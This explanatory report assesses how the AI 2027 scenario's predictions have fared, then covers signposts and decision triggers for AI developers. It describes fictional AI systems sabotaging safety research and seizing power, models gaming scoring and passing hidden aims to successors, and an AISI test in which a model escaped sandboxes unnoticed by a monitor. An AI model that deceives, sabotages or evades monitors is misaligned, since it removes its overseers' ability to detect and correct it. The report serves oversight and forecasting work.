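The story was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. That version was then scrapped and the writing started again. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. In early 2027 the agents come close to automating all coding, and China steals the company's model. By the end of the year, AI systems far surpass the best people at every cognitive task and have acquired goals of their own. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of company managers and officials votes on whether to slow down.

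In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The AI systems pass their goals to their successors, take over most important work in government and industry, and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and has a few months to check that it works. The safer approach does work, though the people involved could not have been confident that it would. Lifland says the authors wanted to show what success might require and avoid seeming too sure of disaster. They also tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

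The scenario gives numbers for computing power, benchmark scores, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the leading company's revenue and valuation, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Separately published forecasts support the story. The computing forecast came early and supplied numbers for the plot. The timeline forecast mostly explained dates that had already been chosen, because moving the main events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story.

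Lifland thinks the story may contain too few strange events. If a dramatic surprise has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But over the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is about 63%. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will therefore describe an unusually calm future.

### How the grades depend on the grader

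In February 2026, the team behind AI 2027 estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 33 months after publication. At the slower pace, that would take 51 months, until mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the date to mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on how AI Futures Project grouped the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so it averaged within categories first and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. For example, suppose progress was at 100% of the predicted pace for all seven computing predictions and 50% for the other eight, which were spread evenly over four categories. The average would be 73% by prediction but 60% by category.

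The authors' choice was reasonable because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and little is about the amount. They also chose the less flattering figure. But graders should fix the weights before seeing the results, because several sets of weights are usually plausible.

A prediction's grade also depends on the starting point used. A critic at the blog Second Thoughts noted that the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, had a grade of only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that this speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower level than the authors had believed in April 2025. For example, if they had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5 and the real rise was from 1.1 to 1.3, progress would be zero measured from the original starting point but exactly on pace measured from the corrected one. Lifland instead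 explained the 17% as a pace 17% slower than predicted, so readers had good reason to be confused.

Even a prediction with an exact number can have two grades. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures "time horizons", the length of tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. By this measure, progress on coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published curve, which contained an error.

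An independent tracker took a different approach and sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions by status in April 2026.

| Status | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody could test yet raises this to 61%, and leaving out the 13 "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. All four figures are correct, but only the 26% figure measures what had already come true, because an "on track" prediction can still fail.

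The choice of which predictions to grade can affect the total just as much. AI Futures Project admits that one passage in AI 2027, about companies training models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out. An author could raise a scenario's score by adding many such safe statements.

### AI 2027 and events up to December 2026

The autumn 2025 review *Checking in on AI-2027* found reality only about a month behind the scenario. Predictions for the end of August had taken six months to come true instead of five, which is a pace of 83%, closer to 65% than a one-month delay suggests. If the pace stays the same, a small early delay can grow to years.

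In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and changed how they measured AI's effect on research, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up.

These are some of the comparisons from the authors' own reviews.

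| AI 2027 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI did in October 2025 |
| OpenBrain's rivals are 3–9 months behind | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
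| In mid-2026, the best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| In mid-2026, China consolidates its AI projects | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | By November 2026, AI was making overall progress at Anthropic an estimated 1.7 times as fast |

The last row changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and concludes that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The row's two figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers only software and the other covers overall progress. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at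 the bottom of that range would probably be behind the scenario.

The scenario has done worse on politics. In it, the American government grows closer to the leading developer, and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs at the company. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use its models. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) treats this as a striking parallel, because the government again saw concern for safety as disloyalty. But the scenario describes people leaving a company the government favours, and here the government turned against a whole company, so a strict grader would call it a miss. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had helped with the original timeline forecast, acknowledges that a story's accuracy is hard to measure.

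The authors' own forecasts have moved back and forth. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", which a company would value more than all its human software engineers, was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. By April these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November all the forecasters on the team said that a more demanding milestone, an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

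Before that last change, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced the delay in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. His announcement now looks premature, but the authors may also turn out to be wrong, because the scenario's most important events are still in the future.

Events that unfold more slowly than the scenario also don't necessarily mean the forecast failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that could match people at almost any cognitive task, but their median dates were later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of them put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, with about a 20% chance of faster progress. Events moving at 75% of the scenario's pace might therefore be close to what he expected.

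### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism of the original timeline model came from a computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. A main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

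5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon would become infinite after 50 months whether it started at one minute or one hour. A model with this curve can therefore predict very capable AI within a few years almost regardless of what today's systems can do, so the curve needs strong evidence.

One argument for some curve of this kind is that an AI system able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. But this doesn't establish when the growth should speed up or by how much. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that the curve was unjustified. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

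The authors released an updated model in June 2025, but titotal said most of the objections still applied. The authors defended their model as the "least bad" one available and argued that publishing it let others find its faults. By August 2026 they agreed that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew how long a task an AI would have to be able to complete to count as an automated coder.

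They added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months instead, the date is about six months earlier.

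All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign. Less than three months later, the group had to explain an acceleration that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance. All three methods had missed it, and they weren't fully independent, since the same people chose the inputs and used a single model of how automation affects research.

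The authors mostly used the model to explain dates they had already chosen, so its flaws don't show that the story is wrong, but they do remove one reason to believe the story's dates. Similarly, if automated researchers do arrive in 2027, the scenario should get credit for the date, but the model will still have failed in 2026.

### Other graded scenarios

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated models that reason step by step, broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, thought a reader who didn't check the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo says it got many things wrong and acknowledges that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The result is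 still impressive, but the most favourable reviews come from people who worked on AI 2027. There is also a selection effect, because people pay more attention to an old scenario that did well than to the ones that failed.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. A scorecard two years later covered eight of its predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. It could count as right if Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, but the grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. An earlier evaluation, *How did Leopold do?*, called revenue the clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026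 and the highest estimate was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that it was only March, so the deadline had not yet passed.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. From 2018 to 2025 it made 69 predictions, with 33 full hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The predictions have no probabilities. Treating each one as certain and counting only full hits gives a Brier score of 36/69, or 0.52, which is worse than saying 50% every time. That score is too harsh, because the predictions are deliberately about unusual events. If similar events normally happen 20% of the time, getting 48% right would show skill, but nobody knows the normal rate.

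Many of the State of AI Report's missed predictions came true later than it expected. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. The report gives no credit for a prediction that is three years early, whereas a grade based on pace would give some. A developer that has to decide this year whether to buy a safeguard needs the strict grade, while a government planning for the next decade may care more about whether events are moving in the predicted direction.

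Among the predictions from 2018 to 2024, the report scored 75% on the AI industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on each of geopolitics and investment. The last two groups had only four predictions each, so this is weak evidence. Still, it fits the record of AI 2027, and many catastrophe scenarios depend on what governments do.

### What a good score proves

A scenario's grade is more informative when compared with other forecasters' results. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Skilled general forecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A scenario that predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred therefore made a less common mistake than underestimating it, and possibly a smaller one.

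But as with the automated-research scenario, correct early predictions can fit a good outcome as well as a bad one. The two endings of AI 2027 share the same events up to the committee's vote in 2027, so even if every prediction that could be graded by December 2026 proved correct, that would not show which ending was more likely.

It can still affect how likely we think the race ending is compared with futures outside the scenario. Suppose a reader gives that ending a 10% chance. She thinks rapid progress by 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if the world is heading for that ending and a 50% chance otherwise. Seeing rapid progress should raise her estimate to about 15%:

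(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15

If researchers instead found that models pass unintended aims to their successors, and she had given that finding an 80% chance in the first case and 10% in the second, her estimate should rise to 47%. That is a larger change than a long list of correct revenue figures would justify.

A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and another of a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. The blog's author similarly argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something slower make much the same predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear before then, though people may have to look for it carefully. Both can be right, because the evidence exists only if someone studies the steps the two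 groups disagree about, and most scorecards focus on the numbers that are easiest to find.

Forecasting skill may not carry over to those steps either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores and poorly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. Nobody has a track record of predicting that milestone or an AI takeover, because neither has happened.

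### When a scenario changes what it describes

A published scenario can affect its own accuracy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip companies then used it to plan, since any company that didn't keep pace would fall behind its competitors. An AI scenario might similarly persuade investors that rapid progress is coming, and their money could help cause it. It could also persuade a government to impose limits that prevent the scenario from coming true.

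AI 2027 reached powerful people. Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it, according to Marcus in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. Marcus worries that such stories give more power to the companies racing hardest by distracting from flaws in those companies' own accounts of the future. AI 2027's authors say they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and they have since called for a pause. Nobody has shown how much the scenario changed any company's or government's decisions, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the AI progress it described.

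If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, an ordinary scorecard will record a miss. One solution is to make the prediction conditional. Since August 2026, forecasts from the AI 2027 team have described what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments impose a long pause, such a forecast becomes void instead of false.

Conditions let an author excuse a failed prediction by claiming that some small reform prevented the catastrophe, so they need resolution criteria too. For the automated-research scenario, the author might say that the prediction is void only if the developer halts training for at least three months because of a safety concern, so publishing another safety policy wouldn't count.

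Voiding predictions can also bias the results. Suppose a forecast gives each of ten developers a 30% chance of causing serious harm if nobody intervenes, and three of them would do so. Managers stop work at the four with the worst warning signs, including all three that would have caused harm. A grader who voids those four predictions will see no harm from the other six developers and conclude that 30% was far too high, although the forecast was accurate and the managers prevented the harm.

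Grading the earlier steps can help here. Researchers could check whether the four models whose training stopped had unintended aims. If three did, and tests in a contained setting showed that their successors inherited those aims, the warning would deserve credit even though no disaster followed. If none did, the pause may have been unnecessary. Developers would have to keep the models and the records of why they stopped training them for researchers to check this.

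## Choosing signposts that show which scenario is unfolding

Most scorecards for AI 2027 used whatever numbers were easiest to find, and few of those numbers help tell a good outcome from a bad one. Military planners and intelligence analysts have each developed a method for choosing more useful signposts in advance. The planners look for signs that their own plan is in trouble, while the analysts look for signs that an opponent is preparing to act.

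### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND wrote *Assumption-based planning* (1993) for the US Army, which had just lost its main opponent. According to RAND's summary of Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), organisations are often surprised because their leaders made an assumption without noticing, or had "forgotten" it. Dewar sets out five steps, which could be applied to a developer's plan to test each research model for hidden aims before letting it grade its successors.

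1. List the plan's assumptions. This plan assumes that the tests find hidden aims, that testers have enough time, and that the company can pay for the computing power.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could break it. "The tests find hidden aims" is both.
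3. Choose signposts that would show a vulnerable assumption failing. Here, testers might start to miss aims that their colleagues have planted.
4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. The developer could give testers better tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. The developer could keep enough staff to grade successors without AI.

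A signpost chosen this way shows that a plan needs attention, but it may not show which scenario is unfolding. For example, testers could miss planted aims at a developer whose models have no unintended aims.

### Intelligence warning

Warning analysts start with the attack they fear, list the steps an opponent would have to take beforehand, and work out which of those steps they could observe. Then they ask whether they would see the same steps if no attack were coming.

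That last question is easy to neglect. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers in London to look for preparations for a nuclear attack, including lights on late at night in government buildings. But those lights could also be on because officials were working late for other reasons or because cleaners were in the building.

Early signposts of an AI scenario tend to have many innocent explanations, and the clear ones tend to come late. Israel had the same problem in October 1973. Egypt had to move troops to the Suez Canal before it could attack, and Israeli intelligence saw them, but Egypt was holding a military exercise, which would have looked much the same. In the last two days before the attack, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. An exercise didn't explain that, so it was a much better sign, but it left Israel very little time to mobilise.

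### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose a regulator gives the automated-research scenario a 10% chance and is considering two signposts, with invented probabilities. Testers might find the same unexplained habit in a model and its successor. There is a 60% chance of this if the scenario is unfolding, and a 15% chance otherwise. Finding the habit should raise the regulator's estimate to 31%:

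(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 0.31

Alternatively, the regulator could check whether agents run most of a leading developer's experiments. The chance that they do might be 90% if the scenario is unfolding and 80% otherwise.

| Sign | Chance if the scenario is unfolding | Chance otherwise | Estimate after seeing it | Estimate after looking and not seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
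| Same habit in a model and its successor | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Agents run most experiments | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

If the scenario is unfolding, agents will very likely be running most experiments, but they probably would be anyway, so seeing this should barely change the regulator's estimate. The ratio between those two chances matters more than either chance alone, and it is 4 for the shared habit and about 1.1 for the experiments. The second signpost is still worth checking because the estimate should fall by about half if agents *aren't* running most experiments, as the last column shows.

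If testers find the shared habit, the chance that the scenario is unfolding is still only 31%. A second sign that is just as strong would raise it to 64%, but only if that sign is independent of the first. If two teams find the habit using the same tests, the second team's report adds very little evidence.

Watching a long list of signposts also makes false alarms likely. If each of 30 signposts has a 5% chance of appearing in a given year for harmless reasons, and they are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. People may stop responding after a few false alarms. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an attack that didn't come, which may have made its leaders slower to mobilise before the attack that did come in October.

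The word "otherwise" can also cover scenarios that differ in important ways. Suppose the regulator gives the automated-research catastrophe a 10% chance, a world with the same automation but reliable tests a 50% chance, and a plateau in AI progress a 40% chance. A sign of rapid progress has a 90% chance of appearing in either world with automated research and a 10% chance in a plateau. Seeing it should raise the estimate for the catastrophe from 10% to 16%, but only because a plateau has become less likely. The world with reliable tests remains five times as likely as the catastrophe, because the sign is no evidence about whether the tests work.

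The percentages can sometimes be measured rather than guessed. A developer could train small models in a contained setting, some with graders that have a planted aim and others with ordinary graders, then count how often the same habits appear in each group. The second group is necessary because a signpost, unlike a key risk indicator, has to distinguish one scenario from another.

### Signposts for the automated-research scenario

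Each row of this table corresponds to a step in the scenario, in order.

| Signpost | Source | Who holds the data | Rival explanation to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents run most experiments, and research speeds up | Computing logs and measures of research progress | The developer | More chips, or a one-off improvement in training, caused the speed-up |
| Models exploit flaws in the scoring of unfamiliar tasks | Training records and tests of released models | The developer, and outside testers for released models | Unclear instructions made the shortcut look acceptable |
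| A model does well in tests but behaves oddly in ordinary use | Test results and usage logs | The developer, and customers for their own use | The model makes ordinary mistakes on tasks the tests didn't cover |
| A successor shares an earlier model's unexplained habit | The same tests on both models | The developer | Both models learned the habit from the same data |
| Training continues while incident reports stay unresolved | Incident records and minutes of meetings | The developer and its employees | Staff found a harmless cause but didn't close the reports |
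| A system reports fewer faults than independent meters record | The system's reports and the meters | Network companies and their regulator | Some meters are broken, or reports arrive late |

The developer holds most of the data for the first five signposts. People outside the company can see the last one clearly, but by then the faults are already building up.

Ruling out a rival explanation can be more informative than finding another sign. To check whether shared data caused the habit, the developer could train two successors on the same data and have the suspect model grade only one of them. Suppose the chance that only the graded successor has the habit is 50% if the scenario is unfolding and 3% if it isn't. This result would raise the scenario's estimated probability from 10% to 65%, whereas the habit alone would raise it to 31%.

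The rival explanation in the first row is already disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may instead have benefited from a change in training that had sped up OpenAI's models a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four public measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived.

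METR saw private evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, so its explanation deserves some extra weight. The next year or so should also help settle the question. A one-off change in training would raise the pace once, and it would then stay at the new level, but the pace should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research.

### RAND's five indicator domains

Sarma and colleagues provide a broader list of things to watch, with five domains and a disputed question for each.

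| Domain | What to watch | Question it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that models can't pass from memory | Can current approaches achieve genuine reasoning, or do they have fundamental limits? |
| Research automation | The share of AI research tasks that AI systems do, and their part in finding new directions | Could AI speed up its own development? |
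| Economic utility | Effects on workers' productivity, use beyond pilot projects, and national statistics | How long does the economy take to change after AI becomes capable? |
| Computing investment | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring improvements | Do current approaches bring diminishing returns at extreme scale? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national security evaluations, such as those for cyberattacks | Are models moving from theoretical knowledge to carrying out operations? |

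They recommend using the list for regular assessment, and are wary of tying automatic responses to it.

Their original table also describes the current status of each domain, but that column was soon out of date. In early 2026, they put the best models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Sarma and colleagues had warned that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advanced quickly, and recommended tracking several indicators in real time. A status column needs at least a date and someone responsible for updating it.

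### Tests that reach their ceiling

ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to work out what to do. People could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

A government that checked this signpost every March would see almost no ability in 2026 and a perfect score in 2027, with no warning in between. The test is also now nearly useless for models run this way, because a better model can't score above 100%. ARC-AGI-3 reached this point in eight months, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach it within two years.

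The test setup also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% on the standard setup, so whether it reached a signpost defined as "a model scores 90%" depends on which setup counts. Whoever chooses the signpost should specify the setup in advance and have a harder test ready before scores on the current one approach the maximum.

Capabilities relevant to AI research, which matter most to the automated-research scenario, are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Sarma and colleagues suggest adding new questions every month and keeping some tests private. This would help with models that have seen the answers, but someone still has to write problems that the best models can't solve.

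### Reasoning that monitors can't read

None of RAND's five domains covers whether people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this monitorability. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how monitorability might decline. AISI then tracked the properties that monitorability depends on while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. Because AISI had published its concerns first, it can't be accused of choosing them to fit the results.

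Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

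AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so we can't infer from these results how often a released model would escape unnoticed, but they show that a monitor can miss more as models improve.

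The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study done at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing anything down. They call this ability an imperfect measure of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

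The main danger of using written reasoning as a signpost is false reassurance. Suppose a developer's monitor has a 60% chance of finding suspicious reasoning if the automated-research scenario is unfolding, and a 15% chance otherwise. If the developer gives the scenario a 10% probability, finding nothing should lower that to 5%. But if half of the relevant reasoning becomes invisible to the monitor, the 60% falls to 30%, and finding nothing should lower the estimate only to 8%. A developer that hasn't noticed the change will still use 5%, and may become more confident with every clean report. It can check whether the monitor still works by regularly testing it on models with planted aims.

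### Data that companies keep private

For most of the signposts in the automated-research scenario, outsiders depend on what developers choose to share. Sarma and colleagues say that inferring from outside how much research AI is doing would be far less reliable than measuring it inside the company. They also acknowledge that a company might not want to share its measurements when its competitors don't.

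Even an outside evaluator with access may be unable to publish what it finds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its assessment, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes review by other researchers especially useful.

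On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made one important signpost public by publishing the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

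Two days later METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covering 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right next piece of text a probability of 50%, a year of progress would raise that to about 51% at the slower rate and about 58% at the faster one. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

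The change began in February, but outsiders couldn't calculate it until late November, nine months later. In AI 2027, AI takes about that long to go from nearly automating all coding to far surpassing the best people at everything. OpenAI's own researchers could have seen the change even before February, because developers measure loss during training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, so that the signpost would also trigger action.

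It isn't yet clear what the faster fall means. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The data fit this fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz adds that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split up text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubts.

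Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A regulator watching only the loss would have missed it. The opposite happened in 2026, when there was a break in OpenAI's loss but, according to Techkoll, no matching break in two capability indexes.

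Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different data, so outsiders can't compare their loss levels directly. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which makes their loss per piece look lower.

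Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing power used to train each model, which would help test gw's explanation. If OpenAI only started training larger models, the loss for a given amount of computing power should be about the same as before. If that loss has fallen, better methods must be part of the reason, but either people or AI could have found them. To tell which, researchers would need OpenAI's records of who proposed and ran the successful experiments.

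## Setting decision triggers at AI companies

Pachocki wants OpenAI and its rivals to agree on limits for pretraining loss. If they did, they would still have to decide who checks the figure, what a company must do when it reaches the limit, and when it may continue. The managers in the automated-research scenario never settled such questions, so their investigation has no deadline.

A complete trigger has six parts. Here is one for the scenario, with invented details.

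| Part | Trigger for the automated-research scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement | After each training run, testers who don't report to the training team give the new model and the model that graded it the same tests. They count unexplained habits that both share and that a successor with other graders lacks |
| Threshold | Two shared habits within six months, from tests that work in different ways |
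| Decider | The head of safety or a named deputy, without the chief executive's approval |
| Action | Halt the training of successors, except for experiments in a contained setting |
| Deadline | 72 hours after testers report the second habit. If nobody has decided by then, training halts anyway |
| Condition for release | Training resumes once a test successor with independent graders lacks the habits and an outside evaluator has confirmed it |

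The deadline includes a default because a head of safety under pressure might otherwise put off deciding. Without a condition for lifting a halt, managers may resist the halt because they fear it will never end, or they may end it as soon as a rival releases a new model.

A trigger also gives people a reason not to find what sets it off. If finding a second shared habit will stop training, a tester whose bonus depends on the next model may explain the habit away. This is why the testers in the table don't report to the training team.

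### Weighing the harm against the cost

A developer should act when the expected harm it would avoid is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose a successor has inherited an unintended aim. In the earlier estimates, there was then a 20% chance of serious harm if nobody stopped, and the harm averaged $10 billion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Suppose also that a halt would prevent 80% of this and cost $600 million in delayed sales and idle chips. The developer doesn't know whether the successor has the aim. If *q* is the probability that it does, a halt is worth the cost when

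*q* × 0.8 × $2 billion > $600 million

or when *q* is above 37.5%. In the invented signpost example, one shared habit raised the probability from 10% to 31%, and a second, independent one raised it to 64%. The threshold for a halt should therefore be two habits.

Cheaper actions should have lower thresholds. Paying people to check a sample of the grades might cost $100 million and prevent a quarter of the harm. That is worth doing once *q* passes 20%, so one shared habit is enough to justify it. Because the checks leave less harm for a halt to prevent, they raise the threshold for halting to 50%, but two shared habits still put *q* above that.

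The answer depends heavily on how bad the harm could be. If the harm averaged $100 billion, the threshold for a halt would fall to 3.75%, below the 10% the developer started with. Waiting for warning signs would then make no sense, and the developer should have evidence that successors won't inherit the aim before it trains them.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would save at most $160 million by halting, even if it were certain that the successor had the aim, so halting would never be in its financial interest. A company therefore can't set this threshold properly unless it counts the harm to everyone else, which is one argument for legal duties.

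### Allowing for lead time

The calculation assumes that the action works immediately, but many safeguards take months to build. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes eight months, the ability will double twice in the meantime. The developer has to start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. In general,

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

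where *L* is the lead time and *D* is the doubling time. Suppose AI agents become dangerous to a particular developer once they can complete research projects that would take a person 160 hours. The trigger should be at 40 hours.

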